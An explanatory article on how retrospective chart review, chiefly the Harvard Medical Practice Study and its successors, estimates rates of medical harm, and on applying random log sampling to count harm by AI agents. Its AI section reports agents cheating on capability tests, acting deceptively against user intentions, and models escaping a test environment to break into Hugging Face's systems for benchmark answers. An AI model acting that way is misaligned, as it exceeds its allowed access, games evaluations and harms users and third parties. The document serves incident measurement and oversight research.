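# Retrospective chart review for counting medical harm, and its use for auditing AI agent logs

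## Why count harm from records instead of reports

Retrospective chart review, also called record review, estimates how often medical care injures patients. Researchers draw a random sample of hospital records after the care has ended. Trained screeners read each record for signs that something went wrong, and physicians then judge whether the care or the disease caused the injury. The best-known use is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered patients discharged from New York hospitals in 1984. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reported the study's main result, that care had injured the patient in 3.7 percent of hospital stays. Later studies in Australia, Utah and Colorado, Britain and New Zealand adopted the design and found rates from about 3 to about 17 percent.

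Hospitals also learn about injuries from incident reports filed by staff and malpractice claims brought by patients. Both produce long lists of cases, but neither can show how often injuries happen. The same problem now affects AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. Most of what the public knows about the harm they do also comes from lists of cases.

### What counts as an injury

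The Harvard team counted adverse events. An adverse event is an injury that was caused by medical management rather than by the disease, and that prolonged the hospital stay, left the patient disabled at discharge or led to death. An injury counted whether or not the care was negligent, meaning below the standard expected of physicians in their community. The reviewers judged negligence separately.

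Brennan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a drug reaction. If a patient reacts badly to an appropriate drug given for the first time, the reaction is an adverse event because the drug caused the harm, but nobody could have avoided it with the technology of the day. If the chart already notes that the patient is sensitive to the drug and a physician gives it anyway, the same reaction is an adverse event due to negligence, though the patient may be no more ill than in the first case.

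Poor care can also do no harm. If the physician overlooks the note about the sensitivity but the patient happens not to react, the care is just as bad, but there is no injury and so no adverse event. The Harvard team did not try to count such cases, and thought medical records were a poor place to look for them. Their negligence figures therefore include only negligence that caused injury, and the total amount of negligence is unknown.

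Harm from failing to act counts as well. In one of the study's examples, a man had rectal bleeding. His physician did only a limited examination of the lower bowel, found nothing and reassured him, though the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to the liver. The reviewers judged that a proper work-up might have found the cancer while it was still curable, and they classed the case as an adverse event due to negligence.

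People also often confuse error and preventability with negligence. An error is a mistake in planning or carrying out care, whether or not it harms anyone. An internist who forgets to ask about antibiotic sensitivity but remembers just before writing the prescription has made an error with no consequences, while an equally brief lapse by a neurosurgeon during an operation could be disastrous. Preventability is a reviewer's judgement that the harm could have been avoided. It is a looser test than negligence because a competent surgeon who meets the profession's standard will still sometimes cause an injury that better luck or a better procedure would have prevented. The physicians in the Harvard study's companion paper, *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991), therefore assessed errors in management separately from negligence.

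### Why reports and claims cannot give a rate

An injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the number of patients who could have been injured. Incident reports supply part of the numerator. They come from people who were involved and chose to write something down, usually not physicians, who may reasonably worry about the effect on their own performance records. *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), points out that these reports lack a denominator. Hospitals can't tell from reports alone whether injuries are rising or falling. The primer notes that some hospitals celebrate a rise in reports as a sign of a healthy reporting culture, while others celebrate a fall because they assume fewer reports mean fewer injuries.

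To find out how much reports miss, someone has to find the injuries another way and check whether the hospital knew about them. The inspector general of the US health department, HHS OIG, has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that reporting systems had captured 14 percent of harm events. Staff had not seen anything reportable in 61 percent of all events. The 2025 follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had missed 49 percent. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, and staff did not consider 46 percent of the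 missed events to be harm.

Hospitals report even fewer events to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported 5.

Over roughly the same period, record review showed a fairly steady rate of harm. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27 percent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25 percent in October 2018. (These percentages are much higher than the Harvard study's partly because the inspectors count milder harm.) But the share of harm that hospitals captured rose from 14 percent to at least 35 percent, so anyone watching only the reports would have concluded that harm had more than doubled.

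Malpractice claims are an even worse guide. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched the Harvard study's records with claims filed in New York. Of 280 patients injured by negligent care, 8 had filed a claim. The paper estimated that there were 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim across the state. That ratio overstates the chance that such an injury leads to a claim, because most of the claims in the sample did not concern a negligent injury.

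*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) found much the same in 14,700 records from 1992. Of the 18 patients who had filed claims, four had suffered a negligent injury, four had suffered an injury without negligence, and ten had no adverse event that the reviewers could find. Of the patients injured by negligence, 97 percent did not sue. They were more likely than those who sued to be over 75, to be on public insurance and to have only minor disability, so a count of claims would underrepresent these groups.

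Negligently injured patients in the Utah and Colorado sample were still about 25 times as likely as other patients to file a claim (about 2.5 percent did, compared with about 0.1 percent). But the other patients were so numerous that they filed most of the claims. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* (Mello and Hemenway, 2004) compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a good test can turn up more false positives than true ones.

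### What a random sample adds

Two hypothetical hospitals each discharge 20,000 patients a year. At each one, reviewers pick 1,000 records at random and check them for injuries.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges in the year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Injuries that staff reported | 60 | 120 |
| Records drawn at random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Injuries found in those records | 40 | 20 |
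| Estimated injury rate | 4% | 2% |
| Estimated injuries in the year | 800 | 400 |
| Share of injuries that staff reported | 7.5% | 30% |

The sample shows that B injures half as many patients as A. B looks twice as dangerous in the reports because its staff are four times as likely to report an injury. The sample can reveal this because the 1,000 records are a known denominator and were chosen at random, so staff's willingness to report did not affect which patients were included. Every patient has a record, including those for whom everything went well, while incident reports leave those patients out.

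The estimate has a margin of error, since 40 injuries in 1,000 records are compatible with a true rate between about 2.8 and 5.2 percent. The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers find every injury and never count one that didn't happen, but real reviewers make both mistakes.

Incident reports remain useful for finding out why things go wrong, though they don't show how many patients a hospital injures. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, an article on improving hospital reporting, notes that first-hand witnesses can describe the conditions behind an incident in detail that people would otherwise soon forget, and that reports pick up near misses. A hospital that wants to know why a pump keeps failing should read its incident reports.

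### AI agents and their logs

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents can do damage during ordinary work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions one that had remote access to a user's computer and made changes that left it unusable. A natural counterpart to the adverse event is the harm event, which is damage to a person, organisation or system that reviewers attribute to something an agent did or failed to do. As with the drug reaction, the definition leaves open whether the agent, its developer or its user was at fault.

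Agents also leave something like a chart. An agent log, or transcript, records in time order the agent's instructions, its actions and their results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. It covers one run, meaning one agent's work on one task from start to stop (a session, if a user takes part along the way). Where developers keep logs routinely, the software writes one for every run, before anyone knows how the run will end. Reviewers could therefore sample and count runs as they do hospital stays. Outsiders seldom see these logs. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases depend on voluntary contributions and usually leave out sensitive information such as an agent's reasoning.

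### A list of 44 incidents

Public knowledge of agent harm still consists of collected cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, publishes one of the better-documented collections, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In mid-2026 it held 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR reports that 18 came from its own capability tests, where staff had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting ones after a quick, ad hoc look. Another 24 came from an AI agent's search of public documents, with 21 from the system cards that Anthropic publishes about its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last 2 anonymously.

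Nearly half the list comes from Anthropic's publications. Anthropic may simply report more, like the staff of Hospital B, so the list doesn't show that its agents misbehave more than others. The catalogue also doesn't give the number of runs that produced the 44 cases, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the project behind the catalogue on terms that let any of them withdraw silently or redact non-public information about itself.

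METR scores each incident in the catalogue for overreach and deception rather than harm, which makes the catalogue closer to a list of bad care than a list of injuries. It would include an agent that cheats on a test even if nobody is worse off, but not an agent that wipes a database because it misread an instruction, since that agent never meant to defy anyone.

Which incidents get onto such lists depends heavily on who looks for them. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a benchmark. They took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, and OpenAI took at least a week from the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.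 *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, an opinion piece from the office of Rep. Lieu, a US congressman, reports that Anthropic went back through its own cybersecurity tests only after that disclosure and found three incidents.

Broader databases have the same weakness. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes one that scans the news media and others that accept submissions from the public, including one that uses a leaderboard to encourage more of them. Databases and laws also define incidents differently. The European Union's AI Act requires actual harm for a "serious incident", while the AI Incident Database also includes near misses. Nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs across a thousand deployments of one model is one incident or a thousand, and anyone who wants to count harm events in logs will have to decide that first.

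In September 2026 METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have actually observed from AI systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The collected incidents establish some facts, mainly about what agents can do and are sometimes inclined to do. But even a longer list of incidents would not show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. The logs might, since they cover uneventful runs as well as bad ones. It is unclear whether reviewers could draw a random sample of logs, judge each run by fixed definitions, and arrive at a harm rate as good as the ones from hospital charts. That depends partly on how good the hospital rates are, and they range from 3 to 17 percent, so it is worth looking closely at how the Harvard team got theirs.

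## How the Harvard study screened and judged hospital records

### Evidence for the malpractice debate

The Harvard study grew out of a dispute about malpractice lawsuits. When New York's government commissioned it in 1986, surgeons and obstetricians in New York City were paying nearly $200,000 a year for malpractice insurance, according to the publisher of *A Measure of Malpractice* (1993), the team's book about the study. Critics argued that lawsuits were an inefficient way to compensate injured patients and deter poor care, while others defended the courts. Neither side had good figures on how many patients medical care injured.

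Howard Hiatt, a Harvard physician who helped start the study, told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, how New York came to pay for it. Governor Mario Cuomo had asked the state's health commissioner, David Axelrod, to propose legislation on medical injury, but Axelrod had found only anecdotes in the literature. Axelrod, a former student of Hiatt's, urged the team to work in New York and gave it access to hospital, court and insurance records. Hiatt recalls apologising to Cuomo for the study's price of about $3 million. Cuomo replied that it would be a bargain, because the state's doctors had spent $1 billion on insurance premiums the year before.

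Because the study had a legal purpose, Brennan and colleagues took their concepts of adverse event and negligence from tort law, the law under which people sue over injuries. A patient who sues a doctor generally has to show that they were injured, that the doctor's care caused the injury, and that the care was substandard. The Harvard reviewers asked much the same questions about each record, whether or not the patient had sued.

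Only one earlier study had tried this on a similar scale. In the 1970s the California Medical Association ran the Medical Insurance Feasibility Study, whose reviewers looked through 20,864 hospital records for "potentially compensable events", a category close to adverse events. They found such events in 4.6 percent of the records, and negligent ones in 0.8 percent. (Brennan and colleagues give the number of events as 870, but that would be only 4.2 percent. A count of 970 would fit the rate, so 870 is probably a misprint.)

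The California result already mattered to the argument about lawsuits. An article quoted in *Medical Malpractice*, a set of course notes from the University of Utah, points out that negligent injuries in California outnumbered claims by about ten to one. Because most of these injuries never led to a claim, lawyers could bring more or fewer cases as their business required, so a surge in claims didn't have to mean that care had got worse.

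The California researchers had used a convenience sample, meaning records that were practical to obtain, so their rate might not hold for the whole state. The Harvard team wanted an estimate for all of New York, so it had to sample at random.

### Drawing the sample

The team picked 51 hospitals at random from New York's acute-care hospitals, excluding federal and psychiatric ones. It then randomly selected 31,429 records of patients discharged from these hospitals in 1984 to represent 2,671,863 discharges.

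To get enough injuries of each type to analyse, the team took extra records from specialties such as neurosurgery and vascular surgery, which treat relatively few patients but carry a high risk of injury. It corrected for this oversampling when it calculated the rates.

An invented patient, Mrs Doyle, illustrates what happened to a record next. She is 70 and has diabetes. In March 1984 a surgeon removes her gallbladder, and she goes home a week later. In April she returns to the same hospital with a fever, and the surgeons find an abscess under the wound and drain it. Her hospital is one of the study's 51, and the random draw picks her April stay as the index admission, the one whose record the reviewers will assess.

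### The 18 screening criteria

The team trained nurses and medical-records analysts to check each of the 31,429 records against 18 screening criteria first, because having two physicians read them all would have been slow and expensive. Any record that met at least one criterion went to the physicians.

The two main papers from 1991 give the number of criteria but don't list them. Later studies reused the criteria with small changes. *Direct medical costs of adverse events in Dutch hospitals* lists the 18 that Dutch nurses used in 2005 and 2006. The left-hand column below follows that list, so the wording may differ a little from Harvard's. The right-hand column gives examples of the harm each criterion can reveal.

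| Sign in the record | Harm it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Unplanned admission before the index admission, for a related reason | Earlier treatment that failed or caused a complication |
| 2. Unplanned readmission after the index admission | Complications that appeared only at home |
| 3. Injury suffered in hospital | Falls, burns and pressure sores |
| 4. Adverse drug reaction | Allergic reactions, overdoses, bleeding from blood thinners |
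| 5. Unplanned transfer to intensive care | A sudden decline that care caused or that staff noticed late |
| 6. Unplanned transfer to another acute-care hospital | A decline that the first hospital could not treat |
| 7. Unplanned return to the operating room | Bleeding, leaks or a failed repair after the first operation |
| 8. Unplanned removal, injury or repair of an organ during surgery | Surgical accidents, such as a cut bowel |
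| 9. Hospital-acquired infection or sepsis | Infected wounds, catheters and drips |
| 10. Other complication | Heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lung after treatment |
| 11. Neurological deficit that was not present on admission | Nerve or brain damage from a procedure |
| 12. Unexpected death | Fatal injuries of any kind |
| 13. Cardiac or respiratory arrest | Trouble with anaesthesia or sedation, or missed warning signs |
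| 14. Injury related to abortion or delivery | Harm to the mother or the baby |
| 15. Inappropriate discharge to home | Harm to patients who left while still too ill |
| 16. Dissatisfaction with care noted in the record | Harm that the patient or family noticed and staff played down |
| 17. Documents or letters that point to litigation | Injuries serious enough to involve a lawyer |
| 18. Any other undesirable outcome | Whatever the other 17 leave out |

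Other teams adapted the list to their own interests. Medical Algorithms, a website that collects clinical checklists, describes a French version that mostly matches the Harvard criteria but adds items such as a documented drug error and poorly controlled pain.

Most of the criteria concern only whether an event happened, not whether care caused it or anyone was to blame, so a nurse or records analyst can apply them without making a physician's judgement. They also produce many false alarms, since many patients go to intensive care or die unexpectedly because of their disease, and their records meet the same criteria as those of patients injured by care.

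Mrs Doyle's record matches criterion 9, because her infection came from an operation in hospital. The nurse marks it as positive.

The screeners reviewed 30,195 of the 31,429 records, or about 96 percent, and marked 7,817 as positive. Physicians read 7,743 of these. The study excluded the other 74, so it bases its rates on 30,121 records rather than 30,195.

Screening cut the number of physician readings by about three quarters, from roughly 60,000 to about 15,500, but only about one in six of the records the physicians read contained an adverse event.

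The remaining 22,378 records matched no criterion. The study treated them as free of adverse events, so its rate omits any injuries in them. Supervisors screened 1 percent of all records a second time to see how much the screeners had overlooked, and estimated the screen's sensitivity at 89 percent.

### How the physicians decided

Two physicians independently read each record that screened positive. Nearly all the reviewers were internists or surgeons certified in their specialty, and the team had trained them for the task. If they were unsure about care outside their own field, they could consult a panel of New York specialists.

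*The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* explains that the team relied on the physicians' judgement to decide which complications counted, because it could not write explicit criteria for every injury that might occur anywhere in medicine. To limit differences between the physicians, the team gave them all the same Adverse Event Analysis Form, which took them through a fixed series of questions.

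The most important question was whether medical management, rather than the disease, had caused the injury. Each physician gave a causation score on a six-point scale to show how confident they were that it had. In later studies that used such a scale, 1 meant virtually no evidence that care was the cause, 3 meant slightly less than an even chance, 4 slightly more than an even chance, and 6 virtual certainty.

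A physician who scored a case above 1 went on to assess the patient's disability and any negligence. But the study counted an adverse event only if the two causation scores averaged at least 4, which meant that the reviewers together thought care was more likely than not to be the cause. US courts apply the same test in most civil cases.

A case can meet this threshold even when the physicians are unsure or disagree. Scores of 4 and 4 count as an adverse event although neither physician is sure, and so do scores of 6 and 2, where one is certain and the other sees little evidence. Scores of 4 and 3 fall just below the threshold.

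When the two physicians disagreed about whether there was an adverse event, a supervisor flagged the record. One of six supervising physicians from Boston then reviewed it independently and resolved the disagreement. Neither of the 1991 papers explains exactly how this third opinion was reconciled with the average of the first two.

In Mrs Doyle's case, the first physician gives a 5 because the abscess formed where the surgeon had cut. The second gives a 3 because diabetes makes infections more likely and might explain this one. The average is 4, but the two physicians disagree about whether this is an adverse event. A supervising physician reads the record and agrees with the first, so the case is counted as an adverse event.

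The physicians also estimated how long each patient's disability lasted. When two physicians disagreed, Brennan and colleagues assigned half of the case to each answer. Mrs Doyle's first reviewer thinks she recovered within a month and the second thinks it took six weeks, so she counts as half a case in each category. The two physicians disagreed in only 4 percent of cases about whether a disability had lasted more than six months.

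### How they judged negligence

The physicians scored their confidence in negligence separately, with the same threshold of 4. Before deciding, they had to record whether the treatment departed from accepted norms, how complex and urgent the case was, what other illnesses the patient had, and how much the profession agreed on the right treatment. They also considered how serious the consequences of the lapse could have been, rather than how serious they were, presumably to keep them from calling care negligent just because the patient had fared badly. If they found negligence, they graded it as slight, moderate or grave.

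The team published several cases to show how it classified them. One patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The patient had needed the examination, the physicians had performed it properly, and nothing had suggested a high risk of stroke. The reviewers decided that the examination had probably caused the stroke and classed the stroke as an adverse event without negligence.

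In another case, physicians performing an abortion perforated the patient's uterus and tore her colon without realising it. She reported severe pain, but they discharged her without examining her. An hour later she was in an emergency room with internal bleeding, and she needed surgery in two stages over the next four months. The reviewers called this an adverse event due to negligence.

Many cases were less clear, and similar mistakes could be negligent or not. Suppose a patient has the classic history of appendicitis, with typical examination findings and laboratory results. A physician who misses the diagnosis has made an error and been negligent. But a surgeon who operates on a patient with the same signs and finds a healthy appendix has done what the profession expects, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

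The reviewers attributed 58 percent of adverse events to errors in management, about twice the share they attributed to negligence. They were less consistent in judging negligence than causation. When a second team reread the positive records from two hospitals, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence.

Mrs Doyle's chart doesn't show whether she received antibiotics before her operation. One physician thinks this omission probably reflects substandard care and gives a 4. The other thinks somebody may have failed to write it down and gives a 2. The average is 3, so the study records an adverse event without negligence.

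### Which injuries belonged to the index admission

The physicians found 1,278 adverse events, but the published rate uses only 1,133 of them because a timing rule assigned each injury to a single hospital stay. An injury often happens during one stay and is discovered during another, as Mrs Doyle's was. Counting such injuries under both stays would have given each one two chances of entering the sample and made the rate too high.

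The team therefore assigned each injury to the stay in which it was discovered. Physicians noted every injury connected with the index admission, and the team then sorted the injuries as follows.

| When the injury happened | When it came to light | Events found | In the rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the index admission | During the index admission | 647 | Yes |
| During the index admission | In later outpatient care | 78 | No |
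| During the index admission | In a later hospital stay | 67 | No |
| In earlier outpatient care | During the index admission | 167 | Yes |
| In an earlier hospital stay | During the index admission | 319 | Yes |

Mrs Doyle belongs in the last row, so her injury counts. If the team had randomly drawn her March stay instead, the reviewers would have seen the April readmission in the hospital's records and noted the same abscess, but the team would have left it out of the rate.

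The 3.7 percent is therefore the share of hospital stays in which an injury came to light. People often describe it as the share of patients whom the hospital injured during that stay, which isn't quite right, because 486 of the 1,133 injuries in the rate had happened before the index admission. Of those 486, 167 came from outpatient care, for example in a physician's office.

The table suggests that assigning each injury instead to the stay that caused it would have missed many injuries. Reviewers found 319 injuries from earlier hospital stays but only 67 that surfaced in later ones. Over a whole state, the two numbers should be roughly similar, because an injury caused in one stay and found in another belongs to both groups. The gap probably arose because reviewers could follow patients forward only through the same hospital's records, so they missed complications treated at other hospitals.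 Counting by cause would have given 792 injuries, or about 2.6 percent of the records.

The discovery rule excludes the 78 injuries found in outpatient care unless they later put the patient in hospital. They represent about 6,300 injuries statewide, and including them would have raised the rate from 3.7 to about 3.9 percent.

### From 1,133 injuries to 98,609

Dividing 1,133 by 30,121 gives a rate of 3.76 percent for the sample, which contains too many patients from high-risk specialties to represent the state. Weighting corrects for this by counting each record as the number of discharges it stands for.

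For example, a state might have 100,000 discharges, of which 1,000 are for vascular surgery. Researchers draw 100 records from vascular surgery and 900 from everything else. They find 16 injuries in the first group and 32 in the second, so the rate in the sample is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8 percent. But each vascular record represents 10 discharges and each of the others represents 110, so the 16 injuries represent 160 in the state and the 32 represent 3,520. The estimated statewide rate is 3,680 injuries in 100,000 discharges, or 3.7 percent.

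In New York, the same procedure scaled the 1,133 injuries up to an estimated 98,609 among 2,671,863 discharges, or 3.69 percent. Each record represented about 89 discharges on average. If Mrs Doyle's record has the average weight, her abscess adds about 89 injuries to the statewide estimate.

Weighting hardly changed the overall injury rate, but it raised the share of injuries due to negligence from 24.7 percent (280 of the 1,133 in the sample) to 27.6 percent. The unweighted sample probably understated negligence's share because it included too many surgical records. Reviewers attributed only 17 percent of injuries from operations to negligence, compared with 37 percent of other injuries.

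The 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from 3.2 to 4.2 percent, or roughly 85,000 to 112,000 injuries. It would have been narrower, about 3.5 to 3.9 percent, if the team had drawn 30,121 patients independently from the whole state. Patients in the same hospital share its surgeons, wards and practices, so another record from a hospital already in the sample adds less information than one from a new hospital. The unequal weights widen the interval further. The resulting interval is about as wide as one from 5,500 independent records.

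### The missing records

The screeners did not see 1,234 of the sampled records on their first visits, mostly because hospitals could not find them. This could have biased the result if, for example, records were more likely to go missing when care had gone wrong.

Several months later, the team asked the hospitals to look again for missing records. It followed up 326 of these at six hospitals, found 154, and reviewed them in the usual way. The rate of adverse events was 2.5 percent, lower than in the main sample, and the rate of negligent adverse events was 0.7 percent.

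That is reassuring, although more than half of those 326 records were never found. The missing records may also have differed from the rest, because malpractice claims were about four times as common among records the team located late (4 in 580) as among the original records (47 in 30,195). That comparison rests on only four claims in the late group, though, and there were too few missing records to change the overall injury rate much. Even if their injury rate had been twice as high as everyone else's, the overall rate would have risen only to about 3.8 percent.

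### How serious the injuries were

Most of the injured patients recovered quickly. The table gives the statewide estimates, with the share of each group that the reviewers attributed to negligence.

| Outcome | Adverse events | Share of all events | Due to negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within 1 month | 56,042 | 56.8% | 22.2% |
| Recovery in 1 to 6 months | 13,521 | 13.7% | 24.4% |
| Recovery after more than 6 months | 2,762 | 2.8% | 29.6% |
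| Permanent disability of up to 50% | 3,807 | 3.9% | 22.8% |
| Permanent disability of more than 50% | 2,550 | 2.6% | 34.4% |
| Death | 13,451 | 13.6% | 51.3% |
| Reviewers could not judge | 6,477 | 6.6% | 30.7% |

Negligence caused an estimated 27,179 injuries, equal to about 1 percent of all discharges. It caused 22 percent of the mildest injuries and 51 percent of the fatal ones. About two thirds of the patients whose injuries came from grave negligence died, compared with about 10 percent of those whose injuries involved no negligence. Negligent care may well do more damage, but reviewers may also be more likely to find fault when they know that a patient died.

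The study's count of 13,451 deaths includes everyone whose death the reviewers attributed at least partly to an adverse event, however ill the patient already was. Brennan and colleagues describe a comatose, ventilated patient whose lung cancer had spread, and who died after a physician punctured the lung while inserting a catheter. The study counted this death, although the patient might otherwise have lived only for hours or days. The reviewers did not estimate how much life each patient had lost, so Brennan and colleagues warn against comparing the total directly with deaths in car accidents, whose victims are usually younger and healthier.

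### Which patients were injured

Operations led to 48 percent of the injuries. The most common single type of injury was drug complications, at 19 percent, followed by wound infections such as Mrs Doyle's, at 14 percent. Diagnostic failures accounted for 8 percent, but reviewers blamed three quarters of them on negligence.

Reviewers found injuries in 5.9 percent of stays among people aged 65 or over, compared with 2.6 percent among those aged 16 to 44. Older people tend to have more complicated illnesses and need more treatment, and they are less able to withstand a mistake. But their injuries were also more often due to negligence, and Brennan and colleagues did not think the severity of their illnesses could easily explain this.

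Injury rates varied even more between specialties, from 0.6 percent for newborns to 16.1 percent for vascular surgery. The share of injuries due to negligence did not differ significantly between specialties. This mattered to the malpractice dispute because neurosurgeons and heart, chest and vascular surgeons faced more lawsuits than most physicians and paid much higher premiums. Their patients suffered more injuries, but the study did not find that negligence caused a larger share of them. Brennan and colleagues concluded that these surgeons faced more lawsuits because of the patients and diseases they treated, not because they were less competent.

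## The studies in Australia, Utah and Colorado, Britain and New Zealand

Between 1994 and 2000, four more teams reviewed hospital records with versions of the Harvard forms. All four kept the two-stage review, the nurses' list of warning signs, and the six-point causation scale. They changed how many physicians read each record and which injuries counted toward the rate. The teams outside the United States also replaced the question of whether care had been negligent with whether the injury had been preventable.

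### Australia

The Australian government's health department commissioned its study in 1994. Two years earlier, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare had tried Harvard's methods in three hospitals and found that, with some modifications, they would work on Australian records. The institute thought a national study would be most useful for improving care, so it recommended replacing the question about negligence with one about preventability. It expected this to make the study more constructive and less antagonistic.

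For *The Quality in Australian Health Care Study* (1995), Wilson, Runciman and colleagues sampled 1992 admissions in New South Wales and South Australia, which together had nearly half the country's population. They picked 31 public and private hospitals at random but lost three, because one declined to take part and two kept their records on microfiche. They drew at least 520 admissions from each of the other 28. They chose the sample size by assuming an adverse event rate of about 3.5 percent, close to Harvard's.

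Nine experienced nurses screened the records against 18 criteria and marked 44 percent as positive, compared with 26 percent in New York. Two physicians from a team of 21 specialists then read each positive record independently. If they disagreed about the injury, its cause or its preventability, they reviewed the record again with a third physician until they reached a consensus. This happened with almost a third of the records. In 1,375 cases the first two physicians had disagreed about whether an adverse event had occurred, and in 906 of these the consensus was that one had.

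The Australian definition of an adverse event was close to Harvard's, but it didn't require the disability to be present at discharge. An injury with no lasting effect and no extra days in hospital still didn't count. In one published example, a urinary catheter caused repeated infections that needed treatment, but the reviewers recorded no adverse event because the infections didn't lengthen the patient's hospital stay.

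Reviewers stopped filling in the form if they gave a causation score of 1 and completed it for any higher score. The 1995 paper doesn't state what score an injury needed to count as an adverse event.

The team also changed the rule for which hospital stay an injury counted toward. The Harvard study had counted each injury only in the stay during which it was discovered. The Australian study counted a stay if an injury happened during it, even if the injury was discovered in a later stay at the same hospital, or if an earlier injury was part of the reason for the admission. The Harvard study would have counted Mrs Doyle's abscess only for her April stay, but the Australian study would also have counted it for her March stay, when she had her operation.

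The reviewers found adverse events in 2,353 of 14,179 admissions, or 16.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 15.2 to 17.9 percent). Almost half of these injuries happened before the index admission and helped cause it. About 47 percent of the injured patients recovered within a month, 14 percent had a permanent disability and 5 percent died. The average injury added about seven days in hospital. Scaled up to the whole country, the results implied that 470,000 admissions a year involved an adverse event and 18,000 patients died from one. Hamilton, Gibberd and Harrison (2014), in *After the Quality in Australian Health Care Study, what happened?*, recall that the government at first questioned the rate.

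### From negligence to preventability

The Australian physicians scored preventability from 1 to 6 and called an adverse event highly preventable if it scored at least 4. About 51 percent of adverse events scored that high. Another 30 percent had low preventability, and the physicians saw virtually no evidence that anyone could have prevented the remaining 19 percent.

As written, the new test looks a lot like the old one. An injury was preventable if it came from an error in management that involved a failure to follow accepted practice. Accepted practice meant what people could expect of an average practitioner or system. Harvard's reviewers had also compared care with an expected standard when they judged negligence.

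The wording differs mainly in its reference to the system. An Australian reviewer could call an injury preventable because a hospital had no protocol or a test result went astray, without deciding that a particular doctor was at fault. For example, a man came into hospital in 1992 with chest pain, and an X-ray showed a large lung cancer that had already spread. He died eight months later. His record showed that an X-ray in 1989 had revealed a lesion in the same place and that an outpatient note had mentioned it, but nobody had arranged follow-up. The reviewers judged the adverse event highly preventable, and they didn't have to say on the form who should have acted on the first X-ray.

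The change may also have affected how reviewers treated gaps in a record. In another Australian case, a woman died from a blood clot in the lung ten days after a gallbladder operation. Her record contained no evidence that staff had taken precautions against clots, and the reviewers gave the case a high preventability score. Mrs Doyle's chart had a similar gap about antibiotics, but one of her reviewers would not infer negligence from it. Reviewers may be more willing to infer that a precaution was missed when doing so doesn't accuse a colleague.

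Preventable did not mean that a good doctor would always have avoided the injury. Wilson, Harrison and colleagues (1999), in *An analysis of the causes of adverse events*, explain that it meant reviewers could identify an avoidable error, and that avoiding it would have made the injury less likely. They went back over the Australian review forms and published some of the scores:

- A man's bowel was perforated during a colonoscopy, an examination with a flexible camera. The case scored 3, just below the threshold.
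- A woman went into hospital with signs of colon cancer, but nobody investigated them. Three months later the tumour had blocked her bowel and ruptured it. The case scored 5.5.
- A man with known asthma received a beta-blocker, a type of blood-pressure drug that can narrow the airways. He ended up on a ventilator. The case scored 6.

Reviewers gave high scores to 86 to 90 percent of injuries involving delays in diagnosis or treatment. Injuries from technical problems during an operation tended to score lower.

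Reviewers' findings about the same injuries can differ greatly depending on the question they are asked. The New York reviewers blamed errors in management about twice as often as negligence, and *Epidemiology of medical error* reports that a later analysis of the same data traced 69 percent of the injuries to errors. Australia's 51 percent is therefore not evidence that its hospitals gave worse care than New York's, where reviewers attributed 28 percent of injuries to negligence.

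### Utah and Colorado

The second American study kept the question about negligence because it was still about malpractice law. According to *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Studdert, Brennan and Thomas, 2000), the team wanted to know whether New York's results would hold elsewhere, since New York had an unusual number of lawyers and lawsuits, and for-profit hospitals had spread since 1984. The team also wanted to work out whether a state could afford no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity that had also helped to fund the Harvard study, paid for the work, and leading malpractice insurers in Utah and Colorado gave the team access to their files. By 1998, political interest in no-fault compensation had faded and neither state had adopted it.

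The team sampled 15,000 discharges from 1992 at 28 hospitals, 13 in Utah and 15 in Colorado. It did not choose the hospitals purely at random, because it wanted to include those that would matter most to a no-fault scheme. But it included at least one hospital of every type, by size, location, ownership and teaching status, and no hospital it invited refused. It reviewed 14,700 of the records.

Nurses screened the records much as they had in New York and passed about a fifth of them on for physician review. Unlike in New York, only one physician read each of these records. Studdert and colleagues suspected that some of the inconsistency in New York had come from training, which six directors had run in different places. This time two investigators, Thomas and Brennan, trained all the physicians.

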